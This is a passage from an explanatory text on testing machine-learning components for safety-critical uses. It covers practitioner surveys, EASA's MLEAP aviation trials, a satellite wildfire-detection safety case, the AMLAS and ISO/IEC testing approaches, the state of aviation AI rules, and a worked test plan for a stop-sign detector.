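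There is little evidence on how well organisations follow such procedures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems after release, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but few direct studies of how hospitals monitor, change or withdraw models.

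## Surveys of practitioners and reports of single projects

Most of the experiments described so far evaluated a testing method. Researchers rely on surveys, interviews and detailed reports of single projects to learn which methods teams use and what happens when one team applies several of them to the same component.

### What developers say they test

*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people in Europe who had worked on machine-learning products with real users. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and social media. Twelve worked in technology, consultancy, healthcare or finance, so their answers are weak evidence about teams that build cars or aircraft.

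All 13 built their first versions in computational notebooks, documents in which a developer runs code a piece at a time and sees each result immediately. Someone working this way notices a column of missing values or an implausible chart. Once the code runs automatically, nobody is watching, and the team has to write checks that do the same job. The interviewees described these:

| Phase | Tests and checks |
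|---|---|
| Data management | Checks for missing values, values out of range and missing features; a halt to processing if the data fail; invented data for testing the code |
| Model learning | A halt to training when the error stops falling; automatic records of every run |
| Model verification | Data that shift from week to week; subsets of difficult cases; trials on a small region before a larger one |
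| Deployment and use | Comparison of two versions with real users (A/B tests); alerts about missing data or unusual predictions |

Three interviewees mentioned automatic data checks and two mentioned drift tests, but these counts do not show how common the practices are, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about each one. One interviewee filtered insurance claims by policy level, amount and disease to find cases the model could not handle, much like testing the stop-sign detector separately in each kind of weather. Several compared current predictions with those of the previous few weeks to spot gradual decline, although a very slow decline would show up more clearly against a fixed baseline.

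Some teams added checks only after something had gone wrong. In one company, a changed database query altered the data without causing an error message. An interviewee there thought the damage could have come close to millions of euros, and the company then introduced automatic alerts. Another team took a published model written in TensorFlow and rebuilt it with LightGBM, a library for decision trees, because its production system used that library. This produced a different model, so none of the original test results applied to it.

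Shome and colleagues list 23 changes that teams made on the way to a working product. None of them is a proof, a search for worst-case inputs or a comparison of the trained model with its converted version. The interviews were about what changed after the prototype, so teams may have run such tests earlier without mentioning them.

In August and September 2025, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues invited people from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation to name the properties that they "do (or should)" usually test. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports 22 complete responses, which named 128 properties that fell into 44 groups. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the answers. Speed of response and bias each made up about 6%, while drift and fairness were each named only twice.

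Lewis and colleagues describe predictive quality as overwhelmingly dominant, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Nineteen per cent is about 24 answers, and someone who listed accuracy, recall and another similar score may have contributed three of them. The words "or should" also cover properties that respondents only think they ought to test, so the respondents may test fewer properties than they named.

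The respondents then rated 30 properties for importance and difficulty. Robustness was among the five most important, along with reliability, testability, ease of deployment and correctness. The five least important included portability, which is the ability to move a component to other hardware or software without unexpected effects, and the ability to work in a related setting, such as British roads for a detector trained on German ones. These low ratings make sense for a model that will never be moved but would be dangerous for the stop-sign detector, given that one of Rane's standard conversions reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 84 percentage points.

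All 22 respondents agreed that considering such properties in tests reveals more problems before release. They were giving their opinion of a statement the researchers had worded favourably, and nobody counted the problems found with and without the tests.

The list of properties is also useful because it separates those a component's developers can test from those that need testing on the whole system. Lewis and colleagues started with 80 groups of properties from standards and earlier studies, and judged that developers could test 44 of them on the component alone. They excluded coexistence, the ability to share a computer with other programs without harming them. The component's developers can't test this by themselves, but they can test the limits on memory and response time that it implies. The list omits completeness and representativeness because the researchers leave data quality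 to a separate model, which they have yet to develop.

Neither study compared the answers with the teams' code or test logs. Such a comparison could show, for example, how many teams that call robustness important have an automated test for it.

### What a single project can show

A detailed project report covers only one team, but readers can check its tests and numbers against each other. A single case can disprove a general claim, for example that a certain measure always exposes poor data. It can also show that a method is feasible with a given amount of data and computing power, but not how often the method works elsewhere. It rarely shows that the method made the component safer, because hardly anyone builds the same component again without the method.

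### MLEAP: three aviation uses

EASA's MLEAP project looked for practical ways to meet the agency's objectives for machine learning. Over two years, the safety company Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods from several phases on three uses. The MLEAP Consortium reported these results in May 2024:

| Use | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
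| Transcribing air traffic control speech | Word error rate of at most 10% | 11.4% on Airbus recordings, 91.1% on recordings from elsewhere |
| Finding dents in aircraft | 95% accuracy | 61.9% average precision |
| Finding lightning damage | 95% accuracy | 41% average precision |
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | Ten safety properties | Seven proved, three refuted |

The Airbus speech system was trained on recordings made at French airports. On similar recordings, it almost reached the target word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the sentence. On ATCO2, a collection with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents, it got nearly everything wrong.

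The consortium also tested two open-source speech systems. After further training on the Airbus recordings, both had error rates of about 15% on Airbus data and 29% to 30% on ATCO2. A team that tested only on Airbus recordings would therefore have chosen the system that performed worst on recordings from other airports.

The consortium attributes the failure to unfamiliar accents, recording equipment and airport names, but another of its tests suggests that accent was not the main cause. The Airbus system's error rate on recordings of simulated air traffic control was 91% for German speakers, 88% for Swiss German speakers and 90% for Swiss French speakers. If accent mattered most, a system trained on French accents should have done noticeably better with the French-speaking Swiss.

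The lightning result comes from only three test photographs showing eleven strikes, of which the model found seven. Even finding all eleven would not have been enough to support the 95% target, because a model that misses 5% of strikes would still find all eleven about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). The dent test was larger, with 193 dents in 522 photographs. Average precision was 69.3% for dents that inspectors had lit with a lamp and 54.5% for those in ordinary light. Requiring a lamp would have improved precision at little cost, but not nearly enough.

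### What MLEAP's data checks found

The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. The methods it tried included general statistics, measures of image variety, searches for missing combinations, neuron coverage and a commercial data-checking tool. No single method measured completeness, and none isolated even some of the factors. The consortium recommends combining several methods and having experts interpret the results.

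The lightning data show why relying on one method is risky. The consortium inferred from the neuron activations on the test photographs that the model had learned a robust representation and that the data were probably quite representative. But the model found only seven of the eleven strikes, and elsewhere the consortium describes the data as too few and lacking some lighting conditions, paint colours and camera angles. Comparing the photographs with one another cannot reveal a paint colour that all of them lack.

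Adding altered copies of the photographs gave mixed results. The consortium created 20 copies of each lightning example and five of each dent example, then plotted the images by their main visual differences. The lightning examples filled the plot much more evenly than before, but the pattern of the dents changed, which could mean that they had become less representative. By a separate measure of variety, the copies seemed mostly to spread out the existing information and add little new. This is unsurprising, because an altered copy of a photograph of a white aircraft does not show how lightning damage looks on a blue one.

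The commercial tool flagged three possible labelling errors in the damage data, but all three labels were correct. For the speech data, a search for rare combinations was more useful. It showed that the data had few recordings of women with certain accents, including Italian and Portuguese, so the team knew where to test further.

For collision avoidance, the consortium adapted a checklist meant to find demographic bias in data about people. It divided the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation into four risk classes. These held 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the data, and the consortium concluded that the two middle classes were underrepresented. However, the number of rows in each class is a multiple of 9,440,496, so the table probably contains ten time values with equally many rows, four in each outer class and one in each middle class. The apparent imbalance depends on where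 the consortium drew the class boundaries, which it admits were arbitrary.

The consortium also misread the distribution of the intruder's angle, describing the angles as concentrated near zero. The quartiles it reports (−π/2, 0 and π/2) are those of angles spread evenly from −π to π, and the reported standard deviation of 1.8586 is exactly that of 41 evenly spaced angles. The mistake did no harm here because the consortium still rated the angles as adequate, but it shows that expert interpretation needs checking too.

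### What MLEAP's robustness checks found

EASA asks developers to check three things: whether retraining on slightly different data gives a similar model, whether the trained model is stable under small input changes, and whether it copes with adverse conditions. The project could not complete all three checks for any of its uses:

| Check | Speech | Aircraft damage | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
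| Retraining | Too slow on the project's computer | Tolerated considerable changes to the training data | Impossible, because only finished networks were available |
| Small changes | Tried on a few recordings | Formal methods hard to apply to so large a network | Seven of ten properties proved |
| Adverse conditions | Held up fairly well until recordings were about 25% shorter | Failed under blur, noise and extra brightness | Not tested separately |

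A single training run of the speech system would have taken an estimated 2,000 days on the project's processor. A smaller version finished in ten hours but had a word error rate of about 100%. The consortium notes that an auditor repeating this check might need access to the developer's computers or equally expensive ones.

The checks of robustness to small input changes were mostly local. For speech, the project added noise to a recording and tried to prove that the system would still produce the same words, but ran out of computing power before finding how much noise would change the words. Numalis, one of the three partners, sells the verification tool used for this analysis, and the consortium cites that tool in its report as an example of the industrial software such work needs. An independent comparison with other tools would therefore be worthwhile.

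Collision avoidance was the exception because its networks have only five inputs. The consortium argues that if the entire operational design domain (ODD) is proved safe, rare cases need no separate tests. The argument is sound, but its condition was not met, because the verifier found 35 counterexamples to one property and one each to two others. The verifier also did not show which parts of the range were safe, and engineers would need that information to decide when a backup system should take over.

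EASA (2024) announced that it had already used the first findings in the second issue of its concept paper. It planned to use the final report in its rule-making on AI and in a working group of EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards. Since then, Stefani and colleagues have proposed numerical limits for representativeness, and verifiers have become fast enough to solve all the competition's collision-avoidance cases. These advances mainly help components with a few numerical inputs. For photographs of damaged aircraft, someone still has to list the paint colours, lighting and camera angles that matter.

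### A safety case for detecting wildfires from space

MLEAP tested methods but did not build a full safety argument for any component. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents one for ACTIONS, a project in which small satellites would look for fires and send short text alerts to the ground. The argument follows the AMLAS process, as in the stop-sign example, but uses a trained model and real test results. The model marks the pixels that show fire. It must find 95% of fires, place them within six pixels (180 metres) of their true position, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

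In a test during development, the first version, which processed square image tiles 128 pixels wide, missed large areas of fire. The training tiles contained too few fires cut off by the edge of the image, so the team split them into tiles 48 pixels wide and adapted the network to match.

On 1,000 tiles of internal test data, the new version missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. The team concluded that the model had found 99.2% of fires, but that figure is the share of tiles it classified correctly. The requirement is to find 95% of fires, which the model met only if at least 160 of the tiles contained a fire.

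The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears. The team counted a false alarm only if the model's map of the fire-free area had an intersection over union below 0.99 with the correct map. A tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, so the model could mark up to 23 pixels as burning in a tile without any fire before the team counted a false alarm. At 30 metres per pixel, 23 pixels cover about two hectares. The team also chose the threshold after looking at the scores, which further weakens the result.

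The independent verification revealed a much larger problem. People from another organisation collected images of five kinds of land, and every urban image failed because the model made numerous false detections. This may be partly due to the training data, which Hawkins and colleagues had already noted could wrongly label intense heat in cities as fire. A model trained on such labels would learn the same mistake. They recorded the model as unsuitable for urban areas instead of retraining it, which narrowed the ODD because their original requirements included cities. One other image failed because the model put the fire in the wrong place, and they could not explain why.

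The verification images also did not cover all the required conditions. The requirements exclude fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, but the testers chose fires that were either less than 30 metres or more than 100 metres across. They therefore tested some fires that the model does not have to find and none between 30 and 100 metres, most of which it must find. They also used images with less than 10% or more than 50% cloud, although the requirements include everything in between.

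The system had not yet flown, so the last tests ran on hardware that imitated the satellite, with real images of Oregon. The team wanted to compare the alerts with fires detected by NASA's service, but the two sets of images came from different times. Instead, people inspected the results and applied three rules of increasing strictness to doubtful pixels. Depending on the rule, they counted zero, four or seven missed fires, and zero, 27 or 96 false detections among the model's 921 detections. The choice of rule hardly affects the claim about missed fires, because even seven misses are less than 1%, provided the inspectors noticed every fire.

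The claim about false alarms is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues say that the model met the limit of 52 a month under the two more lenient rules and narrowly missed it under the strictest. But the strictest rule gave 96 false alarms, almost twice the limit, and the tests covered simulated satellite passes rather than a month of operation with eight satellites. The limit is also generous, because the team applied to Oregon alone a figure that NASA's service produces across the United States, about 52 false alarms among 5,000 detections a month. That is about 1% of detections, compared with 2.9% for the model under the middle rule and 10.4% under the strictest. A stronger claim would need images taken at nearly the same time as an independent record of the fires.

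## Choosing tests for each property and phase

Some of these teams ran tests that could not have settled their claims. The MLEAP partners checked a 95% target for lightning damage on eleven strikes, too few to support the target even with a perfect result. The wildfire team chose its threshold for counting false alarms after looking at the scores. A team can avoid both mistakes by working out what test its claim requires before running it.

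### From a claim to a test

Suppose a team wants to claim that the stop-sign detector works in heavy rain. It can plan the test in six steps:

1. Write the claim so that it could turn out false. "Works in heavy rain" might become: in rain of 4 to 20 millimetres an hour, the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of frames on more than 95% of approaches to a stop sign.
2. Name the property and the phase. This claim is about performance, and it concerns the inference model in the car. A test of the trained model supports it only with further evidence that the conversion did no harm.
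3. Ask what result would refute the claim. Here it would be too many approaches in real heavy rain on which the detector finds the sign in fewer than 95% of frames.
4. Choose a test that could produce that result. A proof for tiny pixel changes could not, because rain changes an image far more. Artificial rain could produce failures, but the team might blame them on the way the program drew the rain, and a pass would be open to the same doubt.
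5. Fix the threshold and sample size. The team could require 93 independent approaches with at most one failure, a plan that a detector with a 1% failure rate passes 76% of the time. If the team finds that too low, it has to plan more approaches now, not after the second failure.
6. Record what the test leaves open, such as rain above 20 millimetres an hour, heavy rain at night if few of the approaches were dark, and every later version of the model.

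The third step eliminates the most tests. It rules out any test whose result could not make the team withdraw its claim, because such a test is no evidence for the claim. It eliminates neuron coverage, for example, because no coverage score would make anyone withdraw the claim about rain. Other tests are better at refuting a claim than supporting it. A search for harmful pixel changes refutes local robustness if it finds one, but is only weak support if it doesn't.

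The table lists the main options:

| Property | Phase | Test | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the requirement | Before data management | Simulation with an idealised detector | Whether the car is safe when the detector only just meets the requirement | Depends on the assumed pattern of errors |
| Completeness | Data management | Count of samples in each combination of conditions | List of empty combinations | Omits conditions that nobody listed |
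| Representativeness | Data management | Comparison with a target distribution | Size of the mismatch | The target may be a guess |
| Label accuracy | Data management | Second labelling of a random sample | Rate of disagreement | Misses errors that both groups make |
| Repeatability of training | Model learning | Retraining with changed data or random starts | Spread of the results | Expensive for large models |
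| Performance | Model learning | Internal test | Ranking of candidates | Flatters the winner |
| Performance | Model verification | Random sample in the proportions of use | Upper limit on the error rate | Contains few rare conditions |
| Performance | Model verification | Deliberately hard cases | Failures to investigate | Gives no error rate for the road |
| Local robustness | Model verification | Formal proof | Certainty within a stated region | The region is usually tiny |
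| Local robustness | Model verification | Search for worst-case changes | Inputs that cause errors | Finding none proves little |
| Robustness to weather | Model verification | Images altered in graded steps | The point where the score becomes too low | Artificial weather may be unrealistic |
| Consistency under harmless changes | Model verification and use | Metamorphic test | Faults, without any labels | Passes a model that is consistently wrong |
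| All properties of the model | Deployment | Comparison of trained and inference models | Changed answers under each condition | Covers one converter, its settings and one processor |
| Tolerance of hardware faults | Deployment | Flipped bits | The most dangerous bits | Samples only a small share of the bits |
| Safe behaviour of the system | Deployment | Simulation, then physical trials | Whether the car stops | Simulators err, and physical runs are few |
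| Performance | Use | Silent trial, or labels for a random sample of recent inputs | Errors on live inputs | Needs labels and time |
| Match between inputs and assumptions | Use | Monitors for drift and unfamiliar inputs | Alarms | Unfamiliar inputs may be harmless, and familiar ones dangerous |

When several tests could refute a claim, it makes sense to start with the quickest. Once the team has tagged the photographs, counting the rainy ones takes an afternoon, and finding a combination of conditions with no photographs can save weeks of training and track time. The independent testers should hold a dated copy of the plan before they open the verification data, so that nobody can change a limit unnoticed after seeing the scores.

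### AMLAS: starting from hazards

AMLAS, the process that Paterson and colleagues illustrate with the stop-sign detector, has six stages. The team works out which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the component (stage 1) and translates them into measurable requirements for the model (stage 2). It then argues that the data are sufficient (stage 3), that the training was appropriate (stage 4), that the model meets its requirements on inputs not used in development (stage 5), and that it still meets them in the finished system (stage 6). Each stage has a diagram template for its part of the safety argument.

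This order makes it hard to run a test without knowing what it is for. It also adds an easily skipped check on whether the model's requirements express what the vehicle needs. Paterson and colleagues suggest that experts review the requirements, or that the team simulate a system that obeys them and watch what happens. For the detector, a simulation would show the team, before it collects any photographs, that the 95% figure has to apply to each sign rather than to the pooled frames.

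A team may have to return to the first stage because of what it learns in later ones. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that their original analysis had missed. The system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue, an error that a test of classification accuracy would not have detected.

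Teams using AMLAS set the numerical criteria themselves. Paterson and colleagues say that open questions include how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify data criteria on safety grounds. They are also still evaluating the process through case studies. Its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace shows that teams can follow it, but nobody has yet compared the safety of components built with and without it.

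### ISO/IEC TS 42119-2: starting from risks

In November 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. Its second part, TS 42119-2, gives an overview of testing AI systems and applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI. A team following it identifies the system's risks, including those from development and maintenance, and uses them to select test practices and techniques. These include specialist tests for data quality and for models, and coverage measures. The document covers any kind of AI system, including those built from experts' rules, so it is much broader than AMLAS.

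A team could apply this approach to the detector by rating each risk for likelihood and harm. "The converter changes answers" is likely and potentially serious, so it justifies a full comparison under every condition. "A wildlife sign gets the wrong wildlife label" may be just as likely but does little harm, so a small sample is enough. These ratings direct effort to the most important risks, but they are judgements, and a risk that nobody has identified gets no test. They also do not determine the sample size, which the team still has to calculate after deciding what error rate it can accept.

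Other parts of the series cover verification and validation analysis, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and AI systems that answer text prompts with text.

### EASA: a list of objectives

EASA's concept paper takes a more prescriptive approach. It sets numbered objectives for what it calls learning assurance, the planned work that gives confidence in a trained component. These are the ones most relevant to testing:

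| Phase | Objectives | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | DA-04, DM-07 | Requirements for data quality, including completeness, representativeness and independence, and checks that the data meet them |
| Model learning | LM-04 | A numerical limit on the gap between errors in development and errors in use |
| Model verification | LM-09, LM-11 to LM-14 | Performance on test data, stability of the training and of the trained model, robustness in adverse conditions, and a check of the limit from LM-04 |
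| Deployment | IMP-06 to IMP-10 | Evidence that conversion preserved the model's properties, an analysis of platform differences, and new tests of performance, stability and robustness |

The last row is well justified because the conversion experiments showed that a model can keep its accuracy and still become less robust. EASA does not require a separate analysis of platform differences if the team does all of the verification on the target platform. That may be the simpler choice for a small network.

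EASA acknowledges that calculating the LM-04 limit for a large network often requires an unreasonable amount of training data. It lets applicants derive the limit from a large separate test set instead, which in effect turns LM-04 into a sampling problem. Applicants set their own acceptable levels for most other measures, so two applicants could meet the same objective with very different evidence.

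EASA also adjusts its demands to the risk. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA explains that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool (formally establish that it is reliable) if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. For example, a program that labels test photographs may need no qualification if people check every label, but it does need qualification if the team relies on unchecked labels for a safety claim.

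### The state of the rules in December 2026

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA applies the objectives of its concept paper, which is not a regulation, to individual projects through special conditions. At first, EASA accepts only components below aviation's two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure would have the worst consequences. A collision-avoidance network that needed either level could not yet get approval this way, however good its proofs.

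Binding rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation would last three months, and a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second. EASA has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Comments on it closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

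EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that would explain how to meet such rules, but it is late. EUROCAE had planned to publish it by the end of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave a later target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting reports due in June 2027. The first version will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

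The FAA's more basic objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft emphasises how developers work more than how the finished model performs. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each model and then show that the deployed system meets them. The six are precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data.

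An advantage of the FAA's approach is that measurements of the deployed model can refute a claim about it, which even a well-kept development log cannot do. But testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires for its most critical functions, so applicants for levels A and B will probably need strong evidence from both measurements and development records. The FAA began with a much easier case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

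The EU AI Act contains no test thresholds. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. These requirements apply to cars and aircraft indirectly, through their sectors' rules, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications.

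The EU postponed the deadlines in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and that other deadlines have moved to August 2028, while the data governance duties stay the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The delay gives teams planning their tests more time to collect data, but the data must still meet the same requirements.

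### Which cases belong in the verification data

Paterson and colleagues favour hard cases in the verification data and do not ask for completeness, while EASA wants all three data sets to be complete and representative. Favouring hard cases is better for finding faults, but complete and representative data are better for estimating risk.

Suppose the detector fails on 20% of approaches to half-hidden signs in fog and low light, and on 2% of all others. If such difficult approaches make up 1% of those on the road, the failure rate in use is

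0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.18%.

A verification set of 200 approaches, 160 of them difficult, would produce about 33 failures. That would give the developers plenty to investigate, but the measured failure rate of 16.4% would be more than seven times the real one. A random sample of 200 approaches would give a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it would contain only about two difficult approaches. There is a 64% chance that the detector would handle both correctly and the weakness would go unnoticed.

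The hard set could also test the overall requirement, but only if it includes every kind of difficulty found on ordinary roads. A detector that finds enough signs in the worst conditions should then do at least as well in easier ones. If the set is full of fog but has no low winter sun, a detector could pass and still fail on clear mornings. Paterson and colleagues do not require completeness at this stage, so the test itself would not reveal the gap.

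EASA's position also has a practical problem. If a combination occurs on one approach in 100,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 approaches for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and deliberately adding it changes the sample's proportions.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Paterson and colleagues do require completeness, but of the data as a whole in stage 3. EASA asks for extra robustness test cases at the edges of the ODD, along with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. A project can satisfy both by keeping two test sets, a random one for estimating error rates and a hard one for finding faults. The project needs no pass mark for the hard set, but it needs to explain each failure within the ODD and decide what to do about it.

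The developers must not see either set until the test. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), by the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group of Britain's Safety Critical Systems Club, allows verification data to overlap with the data used in development. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test data to share no data points with the training and validation data. EASA's rule is better for estimating error rates, because a model can do well on an image simply because it was in the development data. For road signs, even this rule is too weak if the team applies it to single frames, since neighbouring frames of the same sign are almost identical. The team should put all frames of a sign in the same set.

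### The stop-sign detector from data to use

The numbers of photographs and approaches in this example are invented, but the requirements and the main problems come from Paterson and colleagues.

High rain accounts for 432 of the 1,728 combinations the data must cover, and the audit finds real photographs for only 60 of those 432. The team fills the other 372 with synthetic rain and records them as synthetic only. It also has video of 120 signs in real heavy rain. If it reserves 93 of these signs for verification and trains on the other 27 plus the synthetic images, instead of training on all 120, it can find out whether training on synthetic rain prepares the detector for real rain.

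The audited photographs also come from a different camera from the one in the car. Paterson and colleagues accept this because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. The difference could still matter, since a change of file format alone reduced the kidney model to guessing. The team notes, as an assumption to test later, that the cameras are similar enough.

For model learning, the team starts from a network that already works in a self-driving truck, as Paterson and colleagues suggest, because this saves a great deal of training. The team has to check that none of the verification images were among the truck's training data. It uses the internal test to choose among the candidates, but does not use the chosen candidate's score as safety evidence.

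The verification plan, fixed in advance, has four parts:

| Claim | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector falls short on fewer than 5% of signs | 181 approaches in the proportions of use | 4 failures |
| The same holds in heavy rain | 93 approaches in real heavy rain | 1 failure |
| It reports a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames | 913 frames, each from a different place without a stop sign | 4 false detections |
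| No common cause of failure remains unexplained | Hard cases, and images with artificial fog up to the ODD's limit | An explanation and a decision for every failure |

A detector exactly at the claimed limit has at most a 5% chance of passing each of the first three tests. This plan does not give separate error rates for fog and the other conditions, and the team has to record this. Testing each of the 21 levels in the stop-sign table with 93 approaches would take at most 1,953 approaches, since one approach can count toward several levels.

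Next, the engineers convert the model to LiteRT, and the testers repeat all four parts on the car's computer. The limits apply to these results because the claims are about the inference model. Suppose the trained model failed on three of the 181 approaches and the inference model fails on five. The detector no longer meets its limit, and the comparison shows that the conversion is responsible. The engineers can choose new calibration images or a more precise number format. If they use the failed approaches to guide that choice, the testers need new approaches for the final test.

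The system trial begins in simulation and moves to a closed course, where surveyors have measured the position of every sign. The team can therefore test the 1.2-metre requirement directly, which it could not do using the overlap between boxes in an image. On the course, the team repeats some of the tests that the car passed in simulation, especially those in which it only just stopped in time, because in the experiment with small cars more than a quarter of the tests passed in simulation failed on the track. The detector then runs in the background in cars with human drivers on British roads. This is the first large test with the real camera, and therefore the first large test of the assumption that the team noted during the audit.

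Once the detector is in use, one monitor compares the rain with the ODD's limit of 20 millimetres an hour, and another compares the contrast of the images with a fixed baseline to detect a worn lens. Annotators label a random sample of frames every month. Paterson and colleagues also require a planned response when the component no longer meets its requirements, such as switching to another component or mode of operation. For instance, the car could slow down and rely on a map of known stop signs, or prompt the driver to take over. The researchers add slower monitoring to check whether the requirements are still right. A change in the law on how cars must behave at junctions could make them outdated even if the detector worked as well as before.

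### The safety argument and its weakest link

If every test succeeds, the team can argue as follows:

1. A car whose detector meets the three safety requirements misses acceptably few stop signs and rarely brakes for non-existent ones. (Hazard analysis and simulation with an idealised detector.)
2. The listed conditions include everything on British roads that matters to the detector, and the data cover them. (Expert review and data audit.)
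3. The detector meets its requirements in ordinary use and in heavy rain. (Random sample, real rain, hard cases and fog tests.)
4. It still meets them after conversion. (The same tests on the car's computer.)
5. The rest of the car responds correctly to the detector. (Simulation, closed course and silent trial.)
6. The car recognises when it leaves the stated conditions and responds safely. (Tests of the monitors and of the planned response.)
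7. Therefore, the detector is safe enough for use on British roads within its ODD.

In the original example, the third premise is the weakest. Paterson and colleagues add synthetic samples to make up for the shortage of heavy rain, and they allow synthetic images in the verification data where real ones can't be obtained. If the same program generates the rain in both datasets, the detector may learn to handle that program's rain and then pass a test that contains no other kind. Its good scores would not be evidence that it works in real rain.

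The other tests would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of approaches in ordinary weather and in synthetic rain, but on 12% in real heavy rain, which makes up 3% of driving. The overall failure rate is then 1.33%, well within the limit. The random sample of 181 approaches would include about five in heavy rain, and there is a 53% chance that the detector would fail on none of them. The detector would have about one chance in 10,000 of passing the test on 93 approaches in real heavy rain.

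If the team cannot film 93 signs in heavy rain, it can remove heavy rain from the ODD. The argument then depends on the sixth premise, because the car must detect heavy rain and respond before it reaches a stop sign. The team can test this with an ordinary rain sensor and a rain gauge, which is much easier than testing a neural network's perception in the rain.
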